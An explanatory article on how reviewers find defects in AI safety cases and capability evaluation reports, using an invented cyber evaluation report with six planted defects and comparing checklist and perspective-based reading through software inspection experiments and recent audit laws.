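# How reviewers find defects in safety cases and capability evaluation reports

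## What is under review, and what counts as a defect?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models now publish documents that serve the same purpose. Reviewers read these documents to find errors, gaps and conclusions that the evidence does not support. In experiments on a similar task, software engineers gave readers documents with known errors and counted how many each reader found. No such experiment on AI safety documents seems to exist as of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the software results apply to them. That depends partly on what counts as a defect in a safety argument, which is harder to define than a defect in software.

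### The documents

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) connects its spread with a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, after which investigators wanted operators to argue explicitly that their systems were safe. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI models, made safety cases a research topic, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

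Most of what AI developers publish doesn't look much like an engineer's safety case. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks of its own models. It is often a safety case in ordinary prose, with the conclusion in one chapter and the support for it spread across several others. A capability evaluation report is narrower. The testers describe what a model could and could not do, and what that implies for risk. Evaluation reports often supply the evidence for safety cases and risk reports, so a reviewer of a risk report also has to deal with any flaws in the tests it relies on.

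Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented it. The one he examined was, in words that Hawkins quotes, "riddled with errors", and its writers had overlooked the main dangers. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, attributes such failures to writers who presume that the system is safe and collect evidence that confirms it. She adds that they often write after the design is complete, when the pressure to reach a favourable answer is greatest, and may treat the exercise as paperwork. A single accident inquiry cannot show how common such failures are, though Hawkins, who favours safety cases, also thinks that practice across industries is mixed.

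### Claim, evidence and warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an argument in the 1950s, and the notations that safety engineers use build on his scheme. A claim is what the writer asserts. Evidence, which Toulmin called data, is what the writer offers in support. A warrant is the reason the evidence bears on the claim. Backing is the set of statements that show the warrant to be true, rebuttals are the circumstances in which the claim would fail, and qualifiers are the words that mark how probable the claim is.

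Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without proving it. Their strength therefore depends heavily on the warrant, which is the reason the evidence supports the conclusion. A writer who knows the subject well can easily leave the warrant out because it seems too obvious to state.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common system, shows claims as "goals" and breaks them into smaller goals until each one rests on a "solution", which is a reference to evidence. Another system, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses arguments to explain why the evidence supports the claims.

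Hawkins works through a small GSN example about an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and three notes define its terms. The pump is the device described in a particular design document, as shipped to wholesalers. Routine use means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a principle that underlies British safety regulation. The argument then divides into a claim for each hazard in the pump's hazard log, such as low blood sugar or infection. Hawkins would also separate the argument that the risk is low from the argument that the evidence is trustworthy, for instance because the staff were competent or the testing tools sound. Writers usually mix the two, which can produce a long document whose main argument is hard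 to follow.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a template, in the CAE style, for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that evidence sits directly beneath this claim with no argument between them. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves why those test results rule out a novel attack. The objection is to the reasoning as presented, and it does not show that the claim is false or that nobody could supply the missing step.

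### An invented report and its six defects

The paragraph below, including the model and tests it describes, is invented. It is much shorter than a real evaluation report but has the same parts.

> **Invented report.** Model M cannot materially help a cyber attacker before its next review. We tested the 1 March snapshot of M on 40 attack tasks, without the web access and code-running tools that customers have. M solved 6 of the 40 tasks (15%), below our threshold of 20%. This conclusion covers M and all updates to it before the next review. *Results table: tasks set, 40; tasks solved, 9.*

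*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under constraints and claims that rest on capability. It also separates empirical evidence, such as test results, from expert judgement, comparisons with benchmarks and explanations of a model's inner workings. In these terms, the invented developer makes a capability claim and offers one piece of empirical evidence, but never states the warrant connecting them. That warrant would have to be roughly that a model that solves fewer than a fifth of these tasks by itself is of no material use to someone who wants to carry out an attack.

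Six planted defects, meaning errors that the inventor of an exercise puts in on purpose, sit in the paragraph.

| Label | Defect | Kind | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The number of attempts per task is absent | Missing information | Give the number |
| D2 | The text has 6 of 40 tasks solved, the results table 9 of 40 | Internal inconsistency | Check the logs and correct the wrong figure |
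| D3 | The score comes with no statement of uncertainty | Missing information | Give a range around the score |
| D4 | The tested model lacked tools that the product has | Doubt left unaddressed | Test with the tools, or show that they make no difference |
| D5 | Failing tasks alone does not show inability to help a person | Weak step from evidence to claim | Study people working with the model, or narrow the claim |
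| D6 | The claim covers later updates, the tests only one snapshot | Weak step from evidence to claim | Retest each update, or limit the claim to the snapshot |

Information is missing when the writer has left out something a reader needs to judge the conclusion. The reader needs the number of attempts (D1) because a model that solves a task once in ten tries will probably fail if it gets a single try, but a real attacker can try again. The reader needs the uncertainty (D3) because, with only 40 tasks, chance could easily move the score by a few tasks in either direction.

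An internal inconsistency is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. It is the easiest kind of defect to agree on, since a reader needs no expertise in cyberattacks to see that 6 and 9 differ. This one is also serious because, if the table is right, the result is 9 of 40, or 22.5%, which exceeds the developer's own threshold and reverses the conclusion.

The evidence in a weak step may be accurate and still not support the claim. D5 is the clearest case, because the testers measured M working alone, while the claim is about a person who has M's help. That person could do the parts that M fails at and use M to write a convincing email or find the bug in a half-working program. D6 is a problem of scope, because the invented developer extends a result about one snapshot of M to versions that do not exist yet. The insulin pump's safety case, by contrast, names the exact device it covers.

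An unaddressed doubt is a specific way the claim could fail that the writer has neither ruled out nor openly accepted. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Here the developer admits that customers have tools the tested model did not, and then doesn't say what M could do with them. M might still score 15% with the tools, but nobody has checked.

These kinds overlap. One could call D4 a weak step, since its evidence is also about one thing and its claim about another, and some reviewers would class D6 as an unaddressed doubt. Sorting defects is still useful because a reader tends to have to check for each kind differently. To find missing information, the reader needs a sense of what should be there, and to find an inconsistency, they have to compare pages patiently. For a weak step, they have to reconstruct the warrant and ask whether to believe it.

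### Defects on the page and defects behind it

A reader can find all six of these defects from the paragraph alone, but resolving them takes other evidence. For example, a reader would need the test logs to determine whether the correct count is 6 or 9.

Other defects can't be found by reading the document alone. If the invented developer had left out the words about missing tools, D4 would still exist and would be worse, but only someone with access to the test configuration could discover it. Or suppose that M refused a dozen of the tasks and the testers counted each refusal as a failure. A reviewer could see this in the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during a test, but not in the score of 15%. A third sort of problem may appear only in correspondence, such as an outside tester's unpublished warning to the developer that the tasks were too hard to tell models apart.

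Visible defects are those a careful reader can find in the document alone, while finding hidden defects requires data, transcripts, correspondence or interviews. No reading technique, including a better checklist, can reveal a fact that the document neither contains nor hints at. When researchers plant errors in a document and count how many of them readers catch, they measure only the readers' skill at finding visible defects.

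### Why there is no answer key

Two measures are common in research on reviewing. The detection rate is the share of known defects that a reader or team finds; papers on software inspection often call it effectiveness. A false positive is a reported defect that turns out not to be one. Suppose a reader of the invented report lists D1, D2, D3 and D5, and also complains that 6 of 40 is not 15%. The reader has found four of the six known defects, a detection rate of 67%. The complaint is a false positive, because 6 of 40 is 15%.

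Suppose a second reader objects that the developer gives no reason for setting the threshold at 20%. This objection is not among D1 to D6, so strict scoring against the list would count it as a false positive. Yet it is fair, and many reviewers would rank it above D1. A third reader might fairly object that "materially" is undefined. The list includes only the defects its inventor had in mind. A list of software defects can also be incomplete, but software reviewers can often determine whether a reported defect is real by checking the requirements, and sometimes by running the program.

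Safety arguments mostly lack such referees. An inductive argument always leaves some doubt, so someone has to decide how much doubt makes a weak step a defect, and competent people will disagree about that. Counting defects also takes judgement, since one reviewer may report D1 and D3 as a single complaint about poor statistics while another splits D5 into several.

Reviewers also differ on what a document should contain. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise AI safety cases for arguing mainly that pre-release tests found no problems. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with testing as one step among many. By their standard, a safety case that omits training decisions is incomplete. A reviewer who follows the influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, which concentrates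 on the decision to deploy, could find the same document complete.

Reviewers can also disagree about which harms are in scope. Clymer and colleagues cover only catastrophes, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A reviewer with a broader definition of harm will report omissions that Clymer and colleagues would exclude from review.

Reviewers also cannot judge an argument by what happens after release. If a developer releases a model based on a bad argument and no disaster follows, the argument is still bad. The harms in question are supposed to be rare, so a year without one is little evidence of whether a reviewer's objection was right.

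A researcher can partly avoid this problem by planting defects, as in the invented report, and measuring how many of them readers find. This gives a usable detection rate for the planted defects but no reliable count of false positives, because someone still has to judge every objection that is not on the list of planted defects. The planted defects may also differ from the ones that real authors produce.

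### Who asks for reviews

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, ends the largest developers' freedom to decide whether anyone outside the company examines their safety documents. They must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in any American state. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

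The law also lets auditors look for hidden defects. Developers may redact what they publish to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety, but they must give the auditor the unredacted versions and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. They may require the auditor to read this material on their premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor judges whether the developer complied with one section of the Act, which is a narrower question than whether the safety argument is sound. That section requires developers to write a safety framework, follow it and publish summaries of their risk assessments. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could therefore have grounds to pursue a discrepancy like D2. It is less clear that D5, an honest but weak inference,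 would count as a failure to comply. The invented report might also fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and does not mention help to a human attacker.

California began with disclosure, under its law SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the law has them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and it empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Two further laws, from September 2026, regulate who may call themselves an AI auditor but do not require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

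That may change. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include compulsory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, though the legislature has yet to act on them. The advisers also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

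No federal law required such reviews as of October 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would set national standards for independent audits. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that includes periodic independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord, agreeing to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. The accord is voluntary, and as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, it does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

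## How do checklist reading and perspective-based reading work?

In software engineering, a reading technique is a procedure for finding defects in a document. In ad hoc reading, reviewers rely only on their own experience. In checklist-based reading, every reviewer applies the same list of questions to the whole document. In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows written instructions for doing something with the document, such as writing tests from it. Perspective-based reading is a kind of scenario-based reading in which each reviewer takes the role of one user of the document. Much of the research on these techniques builds on a review process that an IBM engineer developed in the 1970s.

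### Fagan's inspections

Michael Fagan started out in hardware, where an error that reached the silicon meant scrapping the parts, fixing the design and running the batch again. He later said this shaped how he thought about the cost of repairs. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he estimated that repairing a software error early in a project costs 10 to 100 times less than repairing it late, and proposed a formal inspection to find errors sooner.

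An inspection has five steps. The team gets an overview of the material, and then each member studies it alone. The team meets to find errors, the author fixes them, and the moderator, who leads the team, checks the fixes. Fagan thought four people made a good team: the moderator, the program's designer, its coder, and a tester. Each was to review the material from the viewpoint of their own job. He preferred a moderator from an unrelated project, for objectivity.

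At the meeting one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud and explains how they will implement it, covering every piece of logic at least once. The others interrupt with questions, pursuing each one only until they recognise an error. The moderator records the error as major or minor and as something missing, wrong or extra. Nobody is supposed to look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. He also limited sessions to two hours, since teams found fewer errors after that.

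Fagan's method was a precursor to both checklist reading and perspective-based reading. He gave his teams lists of clues to past errors, and he assigned roles. However, he didn't give the tester and the designer different ways to read. During preparation, everyone studied the same documents and lists.

Fagan expected reviewers to find most errors at the meeting. Later researchers gave that job to individual readers, partly because experiments suggested that meetings added little. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes a version in which the meeting mainly serves to combine the readers' lists and discard false positives, so much more depends on how each person reads.

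Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from achieving expected or previously specified results. This definition is harder to apply to safety documents than his procedure is, because such documents rarely come with a specification.

### What each reader gets, does and hands over

| Technique | What the reader gets | What the reader does | What the reader hands over |
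|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The document and a form for recording defects | Reads in whatever way experience suggests | A list of suspected defects |
| Checklist-based | The same, plus a list of questions | Answers every question about the whole document | A list of suspected defects |
| Scenario-based | The document, the form and a written procedure | Carries out a task and answers questions along the way | A list of suspected defects and the product of the task |

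Ad hoc reading can work well with experienced readers, but two of them may read in entirely different ways, and nobody can tell afterwards what either one checked. In experiments, "ad hoc" readers sometimes have some help. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, gave their ad hoc readers a classification of faults that separated omissions, such as missing functions, from errors in what the author did write, such as ambiguous or inconsistent statements.

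### Checklists

Fagan believed that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors, and he wanted the prompts to come from experience. An organisation could start by inspecting a representative piece of work and sorting the errors by type, origin and cause, and by the clues that revealed them. It would then rank the types, so that readers concentrated on the frequent and expensive ones, and revise the list as it did more inspections.

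The resulting questions could be specific. Fagan's examples for a design include "Are All Constants Defined?" and a question about whether the program stores values after calculating them. For code, one item is whether a branch tests the right condition, since it might check that a switch is on when it should check that it is off. These questions suited IBM's systems, and IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site that adopted inspections to tailor the checklists to its own work.

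Organisations without such a record often borrow questions from published lists, which Laitenberger and colleagues describe as reusing somebody else's experience of defects. For their experiment, Porter and Votta took questions from several industrial checklists and grouped them under their classification of faults. One question was about what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it.

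In checklist reading, every reader gets the same checklist and is responsible for the whole document. This is simple to organise, and if one reader overlooks something, another may catch it. But no reader is responsible for a particular part, and Porter and Votta expected such readers to overlap a great deal and leave gaps.

Laitenberger and colleagues identify four weaknesses in checklist reading. Checklists often come from past defects, so readers may miss whole classes of defect that nobody has found before. They tend to contain too many questions, with few instructions for answering each one. The reader doesn't have to write down the analysis behind an answer, so nobody else can repeat it. And because each reader has to check everything, unnecessary detail can overwhelm them.

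Another of Porter and Votta's examples, "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", shows the second weakness. An interface is a point where parts of a system exchange information. A conscientious reader might list every interface and look up its definition before answering yes, while a tired one might answer yes after remembering some of the definitions. Both have applied the checklist and given the same answer.

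These critics were all studying scenario-based alternatives, and some of their complaints are about badly written checklists. Fagan wanted each type of error to come with a description of the clues that reveal it. A short list with clear instructions would avoid much of the trouble with length and vagueness, but it would still have no question about a defect its writers hadn't thought of. That seems a particular problem for risk reports on AI models, because developers have been publishing them for only a few years and checklist writers have little past experience to turn into questions.

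### Scenarios

In this literature, a scenario is a procedure for reading. Safety analysts also use the word in an unrelated sense, for stories about possible attacks or accidents.

Scenario-based reading extends the active design reviews of David Parnas and David Weiss. In the 1980s, they criticised Fagan's process for giving reviewers neither specific responsibilities nor systematic ways of meeting them. They proposed that each reviewer read for a particular purpose, with a questionnaire written for that purpose. Scenario-based reading adds detailed instructions for doing the checking.

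Defect-based reading, one of several ways to divide the work between readers, assigns each reader one class of defect. For their experiment, Porter and Votta replaced groups of items from their checklist with procedures, called scenarios, for finding the same faults. One reader looked for inconsistent data types, for example, while another looked for ambiguous or missing information. A scenario reader therefore looked for fewer kinds of fault than a checklist reader, but had more instruction on how to find them.

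Perspective-based reading instead gives each reviewer the role of someone who will use the document. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues developed it for requirements documents, which state what software must do. Each reviewer makes a rough version of what someone in their role would need. The designer sketches a high-level design, the tester writes tests to check the finished program against the requirements, and the user drafts a manual.

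Reviewers using defect-based reading on the invented report might have one person look for missing information, another for inconsistent statements and a third for weak inferences from evidence to claims. Reviewers using perspective-based reading would start by identifying who relies on the report and what they need to do with it.

The perspectives depend on the document being reviewed. *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects* (Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam, 2000) applied perspective-based reading to design diagrams, for which earlier documents already specified what the software should do. The reviewer reading as a designer compared the diagrams with those documents. The tester mentally ran each operation on test inputs, and the implementer checked whether the diagrams held enough information to write the program. Each scenario introduced the reader's interests,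 then gave instructions for extracting information and questions to answer while doing so.

The paperwork is fairly simple. In the experiment reported in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), each student received the requirements document, a list of defect classes, a defect form, a time log, and reading instructions and modelling forms for one perspective. The students then handed in their work for scoring.

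*An Experimental Study on Checklist-Based and Perspective-Based Requirements Reading Techniques* (Musleh, Nordin and Emran, 2022) also describes usage-based reading, in which a series of use cases guides the reader through the document, much as test cases guide a tester through a program. A use case describes something a person does with the system, such as withdrawing cash.

### A tester reads a requirement

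One of the documents Basili and colleagues used describes a cash machine. Under one requirement, the bank's computer checks whether a bank code is valid. A code is valid if the bank issued the cash card. The input is a request to verify the card, containing its serial number and password, and the output is "valid" or "invalid" bank code. Basili and colleagues include this requirement as a sample and don't present it as defective, but it is a good example for showing what a tester does.

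Under their procedure, the tester writes one or more tests for each requirement to check whether the finished program satisfies it. Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam have the tester do this by dividing the possible inputs into equivalence classes, meaning groups the program should treat alike, so that a few tests can represent many inputs. Here the obvious classes are cards that the bank issued and cards that it didn't. The tester writes down a serial number and password for each class, expecting "valid" for the first and "invalid" for the second.

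While doing this, the tester answers five questions. One is whether the requirement gives all the information needed to identify what is under test and set the criteria for it. Here it may not, because the program has to judge a bank code that the input doesn't contain. The serial number might reveal which bank issued the card. If another part of the document explains this, the tester can continue; otherwise, they have found missing information.

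The tester also asks whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. Suppose that elsewhere the document required the computer to reject any request with a wrong password. A card from the right bank with the wrong password would then pass under this requirement and fail under the other. The author may have intended two separate checks, but then the document needs to specify which comes first and what the machine does with the results.

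Another question is whether the test will give the correct value in the correct units. This question is of little use here because the output is only "valid" or "invalid", but it would matter for a withdrawal limit or a time delay.

The tester then considers whether a programmer could interpret the requirement differently, and whether this would affect the test. The password is part of the input, but it isn't used anywhere in the description. One programmer might ignore it and another might check it, so a test with a wrong password would give different results.

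Finally, the tester asks whether the requirement makes sense given the general description and what they know about the application. A stolen card would still count as valid, since the bank did issue it. That is reasonable if another requirement deals with stolen cards, so the tester looks for one.

### Why make anything?

An ordinary reader could easily overlook the missing bank code, because the requirement sounds sensible and anyone who has used a cash machine can imagine roughly how it works. But someone writing a test has to write down an actual input and the exact result they expect, so if the document doesn't provide one of these, the test will have a blank.

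Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam similarly argue that readers must understand a document before they can find its subtler defects, and that the instructions help by making them work actively with the document instead of scanning it. The narrower task also lets readers ignore details that don't matter to their perspective.

The product is also a record of the work. A review leader can see from a set of tests which requirements the tester covered, although this doesn't prove that the tester thought carefully about the tests. Porter and Votta note that readers who work ad hoc or from a checklist have no specific task that anyone can audit in this way.

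Readers may not follow the procedure. In the trial that Basili and colleagues ran with NASA developers, the less experienced ones seemed to follow it more closely. One of them said that without a single perspective, "I get confused trying to wear all the hats". More experienced developers were more likely to return to their old habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do". This might be a serious problem for AI safety documents, since the people qualified to review them often have established ways of reading.

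Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam expect a reader who takes one perspective to be likely to find some defects and relatively unlikely to find the rest, whereas a checklist reader's chances should be more even. They therefore expect perspective-based reading to help teams whose perspectives complement each other, but not necessarily individual readers. This depends on readers with different perspectives finding different defects, which Regnell and colleagues did not observe in their experiment.

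### A checklist for the invented report

The invented report claims that Model M cannot materially help a cyber attacker before its next review. A reviewer might ask the six questions below while reading it.

| Item | Answer | Defect raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the report give the number of attempts per task? | No | D1 |
| 2. Do the figures in the text match those in the tables? | No, 6 and 9 | D2 |
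| 3. Does each score come with a range of uncertainty? | No | D3 |
| 4. Does the report list the tools that the model had in the test? | Yes, it had neither web access nor code-running tools | None |
| 5. Does the report identify the version under test? | Yes, the 1 March snapshot | None |
| 6. Does the report state a threshold for the score? | Yes, 20% | None |

Items 1 to 3 directly cover D1, D2 and D3. Each takes about a minute to answer and requires little knowledge of cyberattacks.

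Item 4 leads the reader to the sentence containing D4, where customers have tools that the tested model lacked. An alert reader would probably notice the problem, but the item covers only whether the developer disclosed this difference. The developer did, so a reader eager to finish the list can answer yes and move on. Item 5 has the same weakness with D6, because the developer names the snapshot and then extends the conclusion to later updates. No item covers D5, the inference from a model failing tasks alone to a person getting no material help from it.

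Better questions would help the reviewer find these defects. "Did the model have every tool that customers have?" would help with D4, and "Does the conclusion cover only the version under test?" would help with D6. For D5, the reviewer could add "Do the tests measure what the conclusion is about?" That question is right, but it is about as general as the one on interfaces, and the reviewer would need a method for answering it.

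### Three perspectives on the same report

Suppose instead that a statistician, a threat analyst and a deployer read the report. Each makes something they might need in their own work.

The statistician rebuilds the results table, with columns for the number of tasks, attempts per task, tasks solved, percentage and range of uncertainty. The column for attempts stays empty because the report omits that number, which is D1. The column for tasks solved has two possible values, 6 and 9, which is D2. The report also omits the range of uncertainty, which is D3, so the statistician calculates it.

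If the 40 tasks resemble a random sample of similar tasks, the Wilson interval, a common formula, gives a 95% range of about 7% to 29% for a score of 6 out of 40, and about 12% to 38% for 9 out of 40. Both ranges include the developer's 20% threshold, so even if 6 is the correct count, the test doesn't establish that M's underlying success rate is below it. A checklist reader who answers no to item 3 has found the same defect but may not realise how much it matters.

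The threat analyst lists the kinds of help an attacker would need, such as finding a weakness in the target, repairing a program that almost works, writing a convincing email to an employee, and deciding what to do after getting in. The analyst then writes beside each one which result shows that M can't provide it. The analyst has nothing to write for partial help because the testers only measured whether M could finish whole tasks by itself, which is D5. The analyst might also find D1 or D4, since both affect what a real attacker could do with M.

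The deployer describes the system as it will run and compares it with the system that was tested. The first difference is that customers will have web access and code-running tools (D4). The second is that M may change before the next review, while the tests covered only the 1 March snapshot (D6).

| Defect | Checklist reader | Statistician | Threat analyst | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, attempts absent | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
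| D2, 6 or 9 tasks solved | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D3, no uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D4, tools missing from the test | Possibly | No | Possibly | Yes |
| D5, failing alone is not the same as being no help | No | No | Yes | No |
| D6, later updates | Possibly | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means that the task or question leads directly to the defect, and "no" means that it doesn't, though a reader might still notice any of the six defects by chance.

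The three perspectives together lead to all six defects and the checklist leads directly to three, but this isn't evidence that perspectives work better. The inventor of such an exercise knows the defects in advance and can write a checklist that covers all of them, or choose perspectives that miss half. The comparison is also between three readers and one. Real readers get tired, misunderstand instructions and skip steps.

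The choice of perspectives can also leave gaps. None of the three tasks leads a reader directly to ask why the threshold is 20%, a fair objection that isn't among the six. Someone who had to set the threshold for the next model would probably ask this immediately, but the team has no such reader.

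## Which way of reading finds more defects in software documents?

Readers who follow a procedure usually find more defects than readers who don't, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether perspective-based reading works better than a checklist. Professional developers at Bosch found more defects in code with perspective-based reading, as did a small group of practitioners who read design diagrams. Brazilian students found about as many with either method, and teams of students in Japan did better with checklists.

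In most of these experiments, researchers teach people a technique, have them read alone for an hour or more, and score them by how many of the known defects they report. A team's score is usually the number of different defects its members found.

### Early experiments on requirements

In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published a comparison of three ways to read requirements documents. They gave 48 students in Maryland a 24-page description of a water-level monitoring system and a 31-page description of a car's cruise control. Some students read ad hoc, some used a checklist, and others used defect-based reading, following a procedure for finding one class of defect. Regnell and colleagues, who review nine early experiments, report that the defect-based readers found more defects, and that the difference was statistically significant. These readers did better on the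 defects that their procedures targeted and about as well as the other groups on the rest, so concentrating on one class doesn't seem to have made them miss the others.

The checklist readers did not do significantly better than the ad hoc readers, even though checklists are the most common aid that companies give their reviewers.

Other researchers then repeated the experiment or tried perspective-based reading. The table gives the results for eight of the nine experiments in the review.

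| Place and year | Readers | Technique | Compared with | Significantly more defects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 students | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 students | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 students | Defect-based | Checklist | On one document of two |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 students | Defect-based | Checklist | No |
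| Lucent, 1998 | 18 professionals | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | 25 professionals | Perspective-based | NASA's usual method | Teams yes, individuals on some documents |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | 51 students | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66 students | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | Yes |

Porter and Votta ran the Lucent experiment themselves and reproduced the original result in full. The three European groups used the same two documents but mostly failed to reproduce the result. In Bari, readers using defect-based procedures had no advantage even on the defects those procedures targeted.

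Hayes pooled the five defect-based experiments in 1999. The pooled result favoured defect-based reading, but the effects varied so much between experiments that a single average doesn't mean much. Regnell and colleagues report two possible reasons for the variation, that the American readers knew the documents' notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. The Strathclyde result is hard to reconcile with the second reason, because the Scottish students benefited from the technique only on the cruise-control document.

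### Perspectives against unguided reading

The NASA experiment, by Basili and colleagues, was the first of these to test perspective-based reading. It compared this method with the one that its readers, who were professional developers, already used at work. They read two general documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, and two about flight dynamics, their own field. With perspectives, individuals found significantly more defects in the general documents but not in the flight documents. The researchers also simulated teams by combining individuals' lists, and these teams did significantly better with perspectives on both kinds of document.

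The students in Kaiserslautern and Maryland read the same general documents and also found more defects with perspectives than with ad hoc reading. In the 1998 Maryland experiment, the advantage was statistically significant for readers with little or moderate experience but not for highly experienced ones, although the researcher used a looser significance threshold for those comparisons. The perspective readers found fewer defects per hour, so at least part of their advantage came from spending more time.

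More detailed instructions did not help further. In Trondheim, 48 students used either the NASA version of perspective-based reading or a more detailed version. Those with the more detailed version took longer, reported fewer possible defects, and had no better detection rate.

These experiments are decent evidence that perspectives help people who would otherwise have no guidance, particularly when the document is unfamiliar. But they can't show that the perspective itself causes the improvement, because a reader who has just learned a technique and has to hand in a design or a set of tests may simply read more carefully than someone told to look for problems. A checklist is a fairer comparison because it also gives readers something to do.

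### Perspectives against checklists in code and design

The largest direct comparison using professional developers was part of a training course at Bosch Telecom in 1998. Laitenberger and colleagues trained 60 developers in three runs of 20. Each developer inspected one module of C code with a checklist and a different module with a perspective. Half of the developers in each run began with the checklist. The modules had between 375 and 915 lines and between 8 and 16 known defects. An experienced developer, often the module's author, had planted the defects to resemble those that testing usually found.

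The checklist had 27 questions, such as whether the program declares every variable before using it. The perspectives were those of a code analyst and a tester. The analyst worked out from the code what each function did and compared this with the specification, while the tester wrote test cases and traced them through the code by hand. Each two-person perspective team had one analyst and one tester.

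On average, teams found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the run and the technique. Perspective teams found more in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, as calculated from the effect sizes and spreads in the paper. The difference in the second run was not significant on its own, even at the lenient 10% threshold that the researchers chose because they expected few teams.

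Laitenberger and colleagues report an average effect size of 1.08 across the three runs. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large. But their formula uses a smaller spread when teams that do well with one technique also do well with the other, which raises the effect size. With the ordinary spread between teams, the average effect is about 0.76, which is still substantial.

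They also made a mistake in combining the significance tests. They report a probability of 0.000016 that chance would produce results as strong as theirs. That number is correct for 2 degrees of freedom, but the degrees of freedom depend on how many tests are combined, and by their own description of the method three tests need 6. The corrected probability is about 0.001. For the cost of detecting each defect, the probability rises from their 0.001 to about 0.035. Their conclusions still hold, but the evidence for them is weaker than they reported.

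Individual developers spent longer with perspectives in two of the runs. In the first, they took an average of 146 minutes, against 115 with the checklist. But they found enough extra defects that the total time per defect, including the meeting, was roughly 7 to 24 minutes lower with perspectives. When asked which technique was easiest, 57% chose the checklist and 18% chose perspectives.

Laitenberger, Atkinson, El Emam and colleagues then tried the techniques on design documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (1999), 18 practitioners read diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. One set described an online quiz and had 21 planted defects, and the other described a sales system and had 19. The practitioners worked in three-person teams and used both techniques, half of them in each order. The perspectives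 were those of a designer, a tester and an implementer.

Teams found 58% of the defects with perspectives and 43% with checklists. The difference in time was even larger, at 56 minutes per defect with perspectives and 132 with checklists. Meetings accounted for much of this difference, taking 13 minutes per defect with perspectives and 47 with checklists. Laitenberger and colleagues had predicted that meetings would take less time with perspectives, reasoning that readers who understand the document better can explain their defects faster and drop false positives sooner.

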